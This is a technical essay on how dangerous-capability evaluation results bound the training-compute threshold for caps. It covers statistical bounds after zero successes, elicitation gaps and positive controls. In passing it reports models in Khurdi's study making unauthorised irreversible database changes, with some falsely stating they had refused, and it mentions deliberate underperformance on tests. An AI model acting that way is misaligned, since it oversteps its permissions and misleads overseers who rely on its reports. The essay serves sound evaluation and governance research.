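# Estimating dangerous-capability compute thresholds when negative evaluations prove little

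## How evaluation results become evidence about a compute threshold

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies and government institutes run these tests on new models and publish many of the results. Each result is about a single model, but developers know how much computation they used to train it, and outsiders can often estimate this. A collection of results therefore also bears on how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous capability. Anyone who wants to limit the size of training runs by international agreement has to make an assumption about that amount.

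A success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that carries out a dangerous task has the capability, but when a model fails, the testers know only that they did not find the capability. A more skilled or better-funded team might have found it.

### Training compute, capability thresholds and caps

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, because most of the operations are on floating-point numbers, the computer's format for numbers with a fractional part. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. In their example, one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centres, runs at 312 trillion operations per second and performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed,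 a thousand such chips would need ten weeks to reach 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because these numbers are so large, people compare training runs by orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order is a factor of about 3.2.

Compute matters because it roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler still call compute an imperfect proxy, because some high-compute models pose little risk and some low-compute models could pose a lot. There is also no standard way to count compute. Training begins with one very large run, called pre-training, and continues with further stages such as fine-tuning on narrower data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because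 the later stages usually added only about 1% more compute when they wrote. The European Union's AI Act leans towards counting everything, as does the definition above.

A model's test performance depends on elicitation, which means getting it to show its full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software built by another team, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration.

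A capability threshold is the level of ability that a laboratory or regulator has defined as dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses such thresholds without relying on a FLOP figure. The company assembles a suite of tasks that represent a kind of misuse, decides at what level of ability the misuse becomes possible, and sets a score on the suite that corresponds to that level. If a model scores below that, the company can argue that the model cannot cause the harm and needs no special safeguards.

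Threshold compute, written T, is the training compute at which a line of models first has the dangerous capability. A line is a succession of models that one developer builds by broadly similar methods at growing scale. T is a fact about the technology, not a number anyone chooses. It differs between lines and falls as training methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year on the slowest estimate, and less than 2 × 10²⁴ on the fastest.

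A cap is a legal limit on training compute, chosen by negotiators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above such a limit. Published proposals set the cap at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). The AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is not a cap, because a developer that crosses it may continue training but takes on duties to test and report.

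As Barnett points out, a cap works only if the models developers can train under it are not dangerous. It therefore has to lie below T for every line it governs, which is why someone setting a cap wants to know T. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but no one can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They use compute as a proxy instead, while conceding that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous.

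### How a bound on ability turns into the opposite bound on compute

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls it a commonplace in AI evaluation that tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, whereas a model that fails may still be able to do it with a different prompt, tool or training. A lower bound on a model's ability gives an upper bound on the compute threshold.

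A rule-out result is a published finding that a model lacks the capability. If the finding is right, the ability of a model trained with compute C is below the capability threshold, so its line will need more than C to reach the threshold. The upper bound on ability therefore gives a lower bound on T, which must be greater than C.

A positive result, meaning a published finding that the model has the capability, reverses both bounds. It puts a lower bound on ability, because the model's ability is at or above the threshold. It also puts an upper bound on T. The line needed no more than C to reach the threshold and might have reached it with less, so T is at most C.

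Allergy doctors deal with the same reversal. *Double-blind placebo-controlled food challenges in children with alleged cow's milk allergy* describes a study that gave children increasing doses of milk protein and recorded the highest dose that caused no symptoms and the dose that caused the first reaction. A child who drinks a given dose without symptoms is at most moderately sensitive, so the dose that would trigger a reaction must be higher. Similarly, the weaker a line of models is at a given scale, the more additional compute it needs to become dangerous.

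Let A(C) be the ability of the model that a line produces at training compute C, and let a* be the capability threshold. The compute threshold T is the smallest C for which A(C) ≥ a*. A positive result at C means A(C) ≥ a*, so T ≤ C by definition. A rule-out result at C means A(C) < a*, but T > C follows only if we also assume that more compute never makes the models in a line less able. Otherwise, a smaller model in the line might have the capability that the larger one lacks. This assumption is usually reasonable within a line, but only the lower bound on T depends on it.

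| Finding about a model with training compute C | Bound on the model's ability | Bound on T | What the bound on T requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability (rule-out result) | Upper | Lower: T > C | The testers did not miss the capability, and ability does not fall as compute rises |
| The model has the capability (positive result) | Lower | Upper: T ≤ C | The test measured the dangerous capability itself |

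Evaluations yield only lower bounds on a model's capability, but the firm bound they give on T is an upper one. A positive result at C lets negotiators say with some confidence that a cap at C or above is too high for that line. They most need to know whether a lower cap is low enough, and for that they have to rely on rule-out results.

### Left-, right- and interval-censoring

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only a range that contains the quantity of interest. Their methods for such data come largely from medicine, where doctors often learn that a disease has begun but not when. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (Cui, 2022) gives the example of a clinic that examines patients at months 0, 2, 5 and 9.

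If a patient tests negative for a disease at month 2 and positive at month 5, the disease began somewhere in between. Cui writes this interval as (2, 5], which excludes month 2 and includes month 5. The observation is interval-censored. A patient who is still negative at month 9 may develop the disease at any later time or never. This observation is written (9, ∞) and is right-censored because the interval has no upper limit. A patient who is already positive at month 2, with no earlier negative test, contributes (0, 2] and is left-censored. In a broader usage, "interval-censored" covers all three patients, because each supplies an interval if a missing endpoint is set to zero or infinity.

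For AI models, training compute takes the place of months. Suppose testers report that a developer's first model, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, lacks some dangerous capability, and that its successor, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has it. If both findings are right and the training methods stayed the same, T for this line lies in (3 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁵], an interval one order of magnitude wide. With only the first model, T would be right-censored, meaning it is known only to be above 3 × 10²⁴. With only the second, it would be left-censored, known only to lie between zero and 3 × 10²⁵.

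Taking the compute of the first positive model as the value of T can bias the estimate when the models tested are far apart in compute, such as an order of magnitude. The same problem arises when a doctor records the date of the scan that found a tumour as the date the tumour appeared. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* accepts that shortcut when scans are frequent and regular, but warns of bias when the gaps are long and advises researchers to record both the last negative and the first positive date.

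Unlike a clinic, which sees the same patient at each visit, a developer tests a new model each time, often one trained by better methods. Suppose the second model came a year after the first, and the compute needed for any given ability fell by a factor of 3 in that time, the slow end of Barnett's range. The rule-out result then implies only that T, under the newer methods, is above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the interval grows from one order of magnitude to about one and a half. At the fast end, a factor of 60, the lower limit drops to 5 × 10²² FLOP and the interval spans nearly three orders of magnitude.

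### Where the clinic analogy fails

Cui's example assumes that the clinic's test is accurate, so a patient who tests negative at month 2 does not have the disease at that time. Klausch, Lissenberg‐Witte and Coupé (2026) observe in *A Bayesian Prevalence‐Incidence Mixture Model for Screening Outcomes With Misclassification* that most methods for interval-censored data make the same assumption, and that it does not hold even for some common medical tests. They study colonoscopies, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a condition that is present. Studies put the sensitivity of a colonoscopy for small to medium adenomas between about 0.65 and 0.92, so doctors miss about 8 to 35 of every hundred.

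False negatives make the lower end of the interval uncertain but not the upper end. Klausch and colleagues describe a patient whose colonoscopies are negative at the start and after three years, and positive after six. If the test were perfect, the adenoma would have formed between years three and six. Because a real colonoscopy can miss an adenoma, it may have formed in the first three years and been missed once, or been there from the start and been missed twice. The negative results make these earlier dates less likely but don't rule them out. The adenoma certainly formed before year six, because a pathology laboratory checks what the doctor finds and corrects false alarms.

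If the testers missed the capability in the first model, T is at or below 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A reader who cannot tell whether they missed it can be certain only that T is at most 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the second model's training compute. The chance of a miss depends on the evaluation's sensitivity, s. If s = 1, the negative result establishes that T is above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If s = 0, the result carries no information, because the testers would have reported the same thing whatever the model could do. For values of s in between, the result makes a low T less likely without excluding it.

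Klausch and colleagues note that medical researchers can usually draw on outside knowledge of a test's sensitivity, but AI testers are in a worse position. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited all of a model's capabilities, and the possible causes of a miss range from poor tools to a model that deliberately underperforms. Google DeepMind's argument from inability has the same weakness. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer that outsiders would fail to cause harm with a model because the company failed, since a malicious group may put in far more effort. A rule-out result at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore hold for what one team could elicit from the model in the time it had, but not for what a determined attacker could.

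Positive results are also imperfect evidence, though less so than negative ones. Barnett and Thiergart caution that it is unclear how far success in one setting carries over to another, and test tasks are usually proxies for a real attack. When a model passes such a test, the bound T ≤ C is firm for the test task, but its reliability for the real harm depends on how closely the task resembles that harm.

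## What zero successes in a fixed number of trials can show

A model that has a dangerous capability may still fail most attempts to use it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Testers who run the task only a few times may miss the capability by chance. As long as the test method stays the same, they can use probability theory to calculate the chance of such a miss.

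In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models access to simulated company databases, ran each task between 8 and 32 times, and counted the runs in which a model made an irreversible change it had no authority to make. No model did this on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did it in 5 of 32 runs of a task that required it to wait for approval. At that rate, a tester would have an 84% chance of seeing no such change in one run, and about a 7% chance of seeing none in 16 runs. Khurdi counted harmful mistakes rather than dangerous capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

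### The rule of three

Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding in each of n independent trials, meaning that the result of one trial doesn't affect the others. It fails each trial with probability 1 − p, so it fails all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a model with a 1% chance of success per trial has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 trials.

After n failures, p could still be any small number, but large values are hard to reconcile with the result. Statisticians usually draw the line at the value of p that would produce n straight failures only 5% of the time:

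(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is therefore close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the formula to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. If a model gives no harmful answers, the exact upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174, and the rule of three gives 0.58%. With smaller samples, the approximation is slightly too high. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an exact bound of 13.9% for zero events in 20 trials, where the rule of three gives 15%.

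The 95% confidence in such a bound is a property of the procedure. If the true rate were one in 174, testers would see at least one success in 95% of evaluations of this size. The probability that the rate is below one in 174 also depends on how plausible high and low rates were beforehand, so it may not be 95%. Testers can run fewer trials if they accept less confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to bound a failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence, whereas 95% confidence takes 59.

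The textbook formula for a margin of error fails when there are zero successes, because it estimates uncertainty from the observed success rate. A rate of zero gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against formulas of this kind for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The bound is also on the success rate per attempt, and an attacker may make many attempts. At a success rate of one in 174, someone who tries 100 times has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 520 times has a 95% chance. Zero successes in n trials therefore can't rule out near-certain success for an attacker who can make n attempts and recognise a success.

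How much a rule-out result shows about the compute threshold T depends on the evaluation's sensitivity s. If the evaluation can miss the capability only by chance, s equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability of at least one success in n trials when each succeeds with probability p. With 520 trials, s is above 99% for a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but only 41% for one that succeeds once in a thousand. A rule-out result therefore supports the bound T > C only for a given success rate. If a laboratory counts a model as dangerous once it succeeds on 1% of attempts, 299 trials without a success support the bound with 95% confidence, but they are far too few if the laboratory sets the limit at 0.1%.

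### How far a clean result should move beliefs

An upper bound doesn't tell a reader how much to change their mind. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. One is that the model succeeds at a worrying rate p, and the other is that it succeeds at half that rate. Multiplying the odds a reader gave the first hypothesis beforehand by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. For a clean result, the ratio is

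Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 trials and a worrying rate of one in a thousand, Λ₀ is 0.77. A reader who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of the worrying one from 50% to about 44%. The result is weak evidence because a model with the worrying rate would show no successes in 520 trials 59.4% of the time.

The number of trials needed grows in proportion as the rate falls. Kaur calculates the following figures.

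| Worrying success rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 trials cleanly | Clean trials needed to bring that chance below 5% | Clean trials needed to halve the odds | Clean trials needed to cut the odds by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

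The last two columns compare a success rate with half that rate, and the two are hard to tell apart. For a rate of one in a thousand, if the alternative is that the model never succeeds, the ratio after 520 trials with no successes is 0.59 rather than 0.77, and halving the odds takes 693 trials rather than 1,386. This halves the number of trials needed, but each step down the table multiplies it by ten.

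How much the odds should fall depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator should then approve a release only after the odds have fallen by a factor of 100, which requires the numbers of trials in the last column.

Kaur assumes that cost limits any evaluation to 100,000 independent trials. Under that assumption, zero successes can't halve the odds that a model has a capability if the capability would appear less often than about once in 70,000 trials. But some automated tests already exceed that limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used a sample of about 700,000, large enough to look for new kinds of misbehaviour occurring about once in 35,000 cases. Simulated conversations are cheap to generate,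 unlike trials in which an expert spends days working with the model on a laboratory protocol.

### When a clean result is stronger evidence than one success

In the previous section, a success was stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur finds that the order can reverse when the comparison is between a whole clean evaluation and an evaluation with exactly one success. The likelihood ratio for one success in n trials is

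Λ₁ = 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The factor of 2 appears because a success is twice as likely at the worrying rate as at half that rate. The remaining factor comes from the other n − 1 trials, which all failed. With 520 trials and a worrying rate of one in a thousand, the single success raises the odds of the worrying rate by a factor of Λ₁ = 1.54. A clean result would lower them by a factor of 1.3, so the success is the stronger evidence. At a worrying rate of one in 500, the success raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2, while a clean result would lower them by a factor of 1.7.

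If a model's success rate p is about 0.69/n, it has an even chance of producing no successes in n independent trials, and it would average about 0.7 successes over the whole evaluation. That rate is about one in 750 for 520 trials and one in 144,000 for 100,000 trials. Zero successes are informative when a model with the worrying rate would be expected to produce several, but mean little when it would almost certainly produce none.

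At rates more than twice the crossing rate, one success is also evidence of safety. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts should produce about five successes in 520 trials, and a model with half that rate should produce between two and three. Seeing only one success favours the lower rate by a factor of about 7, and seeing none favours it by a factor of about 14. So for most of the range where zero successes is the stronger evidence, one success is slightly weaker evidence of the same thing.

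The reversal also depends on both hypotheses allowing some successes. If the question is whether the model can do something at all, the success rate under the alternative is zero, so one genuine success settles the matter, which no number of failures can do. Kaur makes a similar point about successes that testers can reproduce. If they would record a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. Kaur adds that zero successes provide almost no evidence on this question, however many trials there are. That is true only if a capable model's success rate could be arbitrarily low. If every capable model has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that one would fail 10,000 times in a row is below one in 20,000.

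Whether a dangerous capability lies above or below the crossing rate depends on how often a capable model would succeed at the test task. If it would solve a short hacking exercise on a tenth of its attempts, it would be unlikely to fail 29 trials in a row. The ability to complete long tasks is harder to rule out. A model with an even chance at each of ten successive steps completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so testers would need around 3,000 trials without a success to rule it out with similar confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical bounds on the chance that an AI agent finishes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, but warns that these bounds hold only under modelling assumptions that audits don't test.

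Kaur declines to say which side chemical, biological and nuclear weapons capabilities fall on, because researchers dispute the underlying rates and have mostly not measured them.

### Fixing the threshold first, and stopping early

Someone who publishes a rule-out result should say what success rate it rules out. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, frames the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. The testers choose a safety threshold p₀ and assume that the model's true success rate is at least that high. They reject this assumption only if a model with rate p₀ would rarely do as badly as the one tested. With zero successes and a 5% error rate, the test reduces to the bound above. It also covers evaluations with a few successes. One success in 520 trials, for instance, raises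 the upper bound from 0.57% to about 0.9%.

A test can also fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below p₀. Suppose p₀ is 1% and the testers run 299 trials, the minimum that allows a pass, so the model passes only if it has no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still fail about 26% of the time. A test with high statistical power has a good chance of clearing such models, but it needs more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds that their policy claims implied.

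Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also show how to use fewer trials by checking the results along the way. The sequential probability ratio test updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the ratio is high or low enough. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, each failure lowers the ratio by about half a percent, and each success doubles it. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, an unbroken run of failures ends the test after 585 trials, and a success along the way adds about 138. They report that when the capability is absent, sequential testing gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test while using up to 40% fewer trials on average.

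Testers can't get this saving by running an ordinary test and stopping when the results look good. If they recalculate a 95% bound after each batch and stop once it falls below the target, they get several chances to pass, and the real error rate rises above 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a running score that avoids this problem. If the hypothesis under test is true, the score's expected value never exceeds 1, whenever the auditor stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Auditors can therefore choose each test based on earlier results. A Bayesian analysis, which updates a prior belief about p, also stays valid whatever stopping rule the testers use. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cautions that a Bayesian analysis can still go wrong if the testers select questions adaptively or the model changes during the evaluation.

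Testing for many capabilities further raises the number of trials needed. If a laboratory tests for ten capabilities and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the model on each, the risk of at least one wrong clearance may be as high as 50%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so for ten capabilities the bound after n clean trials is about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength and is less strict with the weaker ones.

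### Related trials count for less

All of these formulas require independent trials. But evaluations often consist of many variations on a few templates or many attempts at a few tasks, and a model that fails one variation or attempt will probably fail the next. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each related group and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

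*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. If a dangerous-capability evaluation had the same structure and found no successes, applying the rule of three to the effective sample size would give an upper bound on the success rate of one in 136, compared with one in 800 if all 2,400 trials were treated as independent.

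More attempts at the same prompts would barely help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeating an item can never yield more than 1/ρ independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same item. With a correlation of 0.258, that is just under four per prompt, or about 465 for all 120 prompts. Testers who want to know how a model performs across a class of tasks therefore need more tasks. If they want to know only how often it succeeds at one task, repeated runs from a fresh start count as independent.

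The effective sample size is only an approximation. Kaur advises against putting it into the exact formula and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* compared methods on grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model of this kind produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

Published results often omit the information readers need to make the correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 says that four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response, but the company sampled five responses to each prompt. As Kaur observes, the report doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

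*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results from several developers and found that they counted different things. OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity. A model that fails one challenge 30 times may still have a success rate of up to 9.5% on it, or up to 45% if it has failed only 5 times. A reported 0% may also include some successes, because two successes in 520 trials round to 0%.

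The most extreme grouping occurs when a human expert attacks a model and adapts each prompt to the last response. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such prompts as one trial. To get a second, testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. One such trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 9. If fixed prompts would succeed once in a thousand trials on a dangerous model and half as often on an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 trials with no successes to lower the odds by the same factor.

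### What more trials cannot fix

The campaign is informative because it succeeds much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones. Kaur shows that if the two success rates are equal, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and a failure provides no evidence. This happens when a method can't elicit the capability at all, because capable and incapable models both fail every trial, and the ratio stays at 1 however many trials are run. The upper bound on p still shrinks towards zero with more trials, and it is correct, but p is only the success rate under that method.

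Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo reached 5% with weaker supporting software and 71% with better software. More trials with the weaker software would have measured the 5% more precisely, but they would not have revealed that the model could reach 71%.

Running more trials also does not correct a fault in the scoring. In Khurdi's experiments, models from one family made the forbidden change while stating that they had refused. A grader who read only the transcripts would have marked those runs as safe, however many there were. Khurdi detected the changes by comparing the database before and after each run. For dangerous capabilities, testers can check a method by trying it on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

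## Why a negative result depends on how hard the testers tried

When testers report that a model failed, they have tried only certain prompts and tools with a limited amount of computing time. Someone who tried more could get the model to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that a failure sets no upper bound on a model's ability, and they argue that more thorough testing doesn't remove the problem.

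Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve the problem either, because models can pick up skills from material in their prompts (in-context learning). A model that narrowly fails at every component skill may look safe, but Barnett and Thiergart think it could plausibly reach the required level this way.

Failing to elicit a capability never proves that a model lacks it, but how much the failure counts as evidence depends on the evaluation's sensitivity. Barnett and Thiergart write that such a failure is not strong evidence on its own, which is right as long as nobody knows how sensitive the evaluation was.

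### One model under two tests

Barnett and Thiergart's main example, the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's result from 5% to 71% and then 100%, comes from two reports. The 5% is from *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests that Meta published that April. The relevant test used buffer overflows, flaws that let an input overrun its own area of memory and change neighbouring values. The model read the source code of a small program and had to supply an input that would change such a value to a number in a target range. Changing the value at all earned half a point, and hitting the range earned a full point.

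GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. From all their exploitation tests, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security research team, gave the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, the same challenges. The original prompt had required a bare answer in a fixed format, with no reasoning and no chance to try anything out. Glazunov and Brand let the model reason at length and gave it a code browser, a debugger and a tool for running Python scripts. It could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and software automatically checked whether each attempt had worked. The model scored 0.71 with one attempt per challenge and 1.00 with ten.

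These figures are average scores, so 0.05 does not mean that the model exploited 5% of the flaws. When Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt on four models, every solution earned only half a point. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.20 with 20 attempts, and they expected scores under that prompt to level off at around 0.50. The model never completed an exploit under the old method, and probably would not have done so with more attempts. With the new method, it exploited every flaw within ten attempts.

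The model's training compute was the same in both tests. Anyone who took the failures under the old prompt as proof that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't do this task would have concluded that the threshold compute T was above the model's training compute. T was actually at or below that level.

Better tools did not help every model as much. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored 0.19 with the original prompt and 0.21 in the new environment. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in the new environment, and 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. On a harder set of memory flaws, from which they had removed an unintended easy solution, GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.32 to 0.55.

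Glazunov and Brand's retest removed much of the evidence for Meta's conclusion but did not show that the conclusion was false. They did not conclude that the models were dangerous, and they thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would make a difference to security researchers' daily work.

### What later users may have that testers lacked

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements that don't come from a better base model, and describes three main kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation while the model works on a task. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, narrow fine-tuning and software that coordinates several copies of a model. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer doesn't have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

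The UK AI Security Institute measured inference gain directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. It measured computation in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, and allowed ten to a thousand times as many as evaluators usually do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Larger budgets substantially improved results on that exam, hard mathematics, command-line tasks and hacking, and helped less on the other benchmarks. The institute deliberately used simple methods, so more elaborate ones might produce larger gains.

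Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. In September 2026, outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have this capability, but they had doubts about the testing. One task was to model and design RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. A million tokens cost $50 at the price of a related Anthropic model, while researchers with the relevant skills earn the equivalent of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources. They couldn't tell whether a larger budget would have raised the model's score, so they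 asked Anthropic to provide one, publish how the score changes with the budget, or justify the token limit.

Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on the judgement of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers could still accept the conclusion because the evidence as a whole made the capability seem unlikely. But neither they nor Anthropic could quantify how often this evaluation would have missed the capability.

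Systems gain can have a large effect too. According to *Frontier Lag*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2024 that on certain tasks, how a model's ability was elicited mattered much more than which version of the model was used. Goemans and colleagues note that supporting software is cheap compared with training a model, and that once someone knows how to build it, the method spreads freely. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in 2025 and used it for espionage.

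Asset gain is the hardest to estimate, because outsiders can't see the assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. If a government held data that valuable for a dangerous task, testers without the data could place the threshold a thousand times too high for that government.

One objection is that the base model still limits what any of these additions can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. GPT-3.5 Turbo's small improvement in Project Zero's environment is also consistent with the objection. They reply that even if the most capable systems still need the best models, cheap additions let more people reach a dangerous level of capability.

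Some evidence also suggests that weaker models can gain more from supporting software. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote such software for weaker ones, and it helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. The benchmarks tested reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals, so the result may not carry over to hacking or biology. If it does, a result that rules out a dangerous capability can become less reliable over time, because each new generation of models can build better tools for the old ones.

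When a later evaluation succeeds where an earlier one failed, it is often unclear how much the earlier testers missed. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that an earlier study by their institution, RAND, found no statistically significant benefit from giving people AI help with hacking tasks, and that participants almost never solved the harder challenges. In the new study, AI agents available in April 2026 made hacking capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people without expertise. But RAND changed both the models and the method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better elicitation from that of better models. The GPT-4 Turbo case is more informative because the model stayed the same.

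### Measuring sensitivity with positive controls

Two kinds of miss lower an evaluation's sensitivity, s. The method may be unable to draw the capability out at all, or it may be able to but fail by chance in every trial. Suppose a method works on a fraction e of capable models, and that on those models each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p. Then

s = e × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Running more trials brings the expression in brackets close to 1, but it can't raise s above e. If a method works on only 70% of capable models, it will miss at least 30% of them however many trials the testers run.

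Testers estimate s by running the full evaluation on several positive controls and counting how often they find the capability. They use the same tools, budget and time limit as for the model under test. The testers should not know which models are controls, or they may try harder on those.

A perfect record on a few controls is only moderately reassuring. If testers find the capability in all of ten independent controls, the 95% lower limit on s is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. They would need 59 controls without a miss to raise that limit to 95%.

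Sensitivity on its own doesn't determine how much a failure should change a reader's mind. Kaur uses two elicitation rates. The first, q₁, is the probability that a procedure succeeds against a model whose risk is too high, and the second, q₀, is the probability that it succeeds against a model whose risk is acceptable. For an evaluation that consists of one attempt at the procedure, q₁ is the sensitivity. The rate q₀ can be above zero because the test task may be easier than the real harm, or because the testers sometimes mistake harmless output for dangerous output. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

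Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

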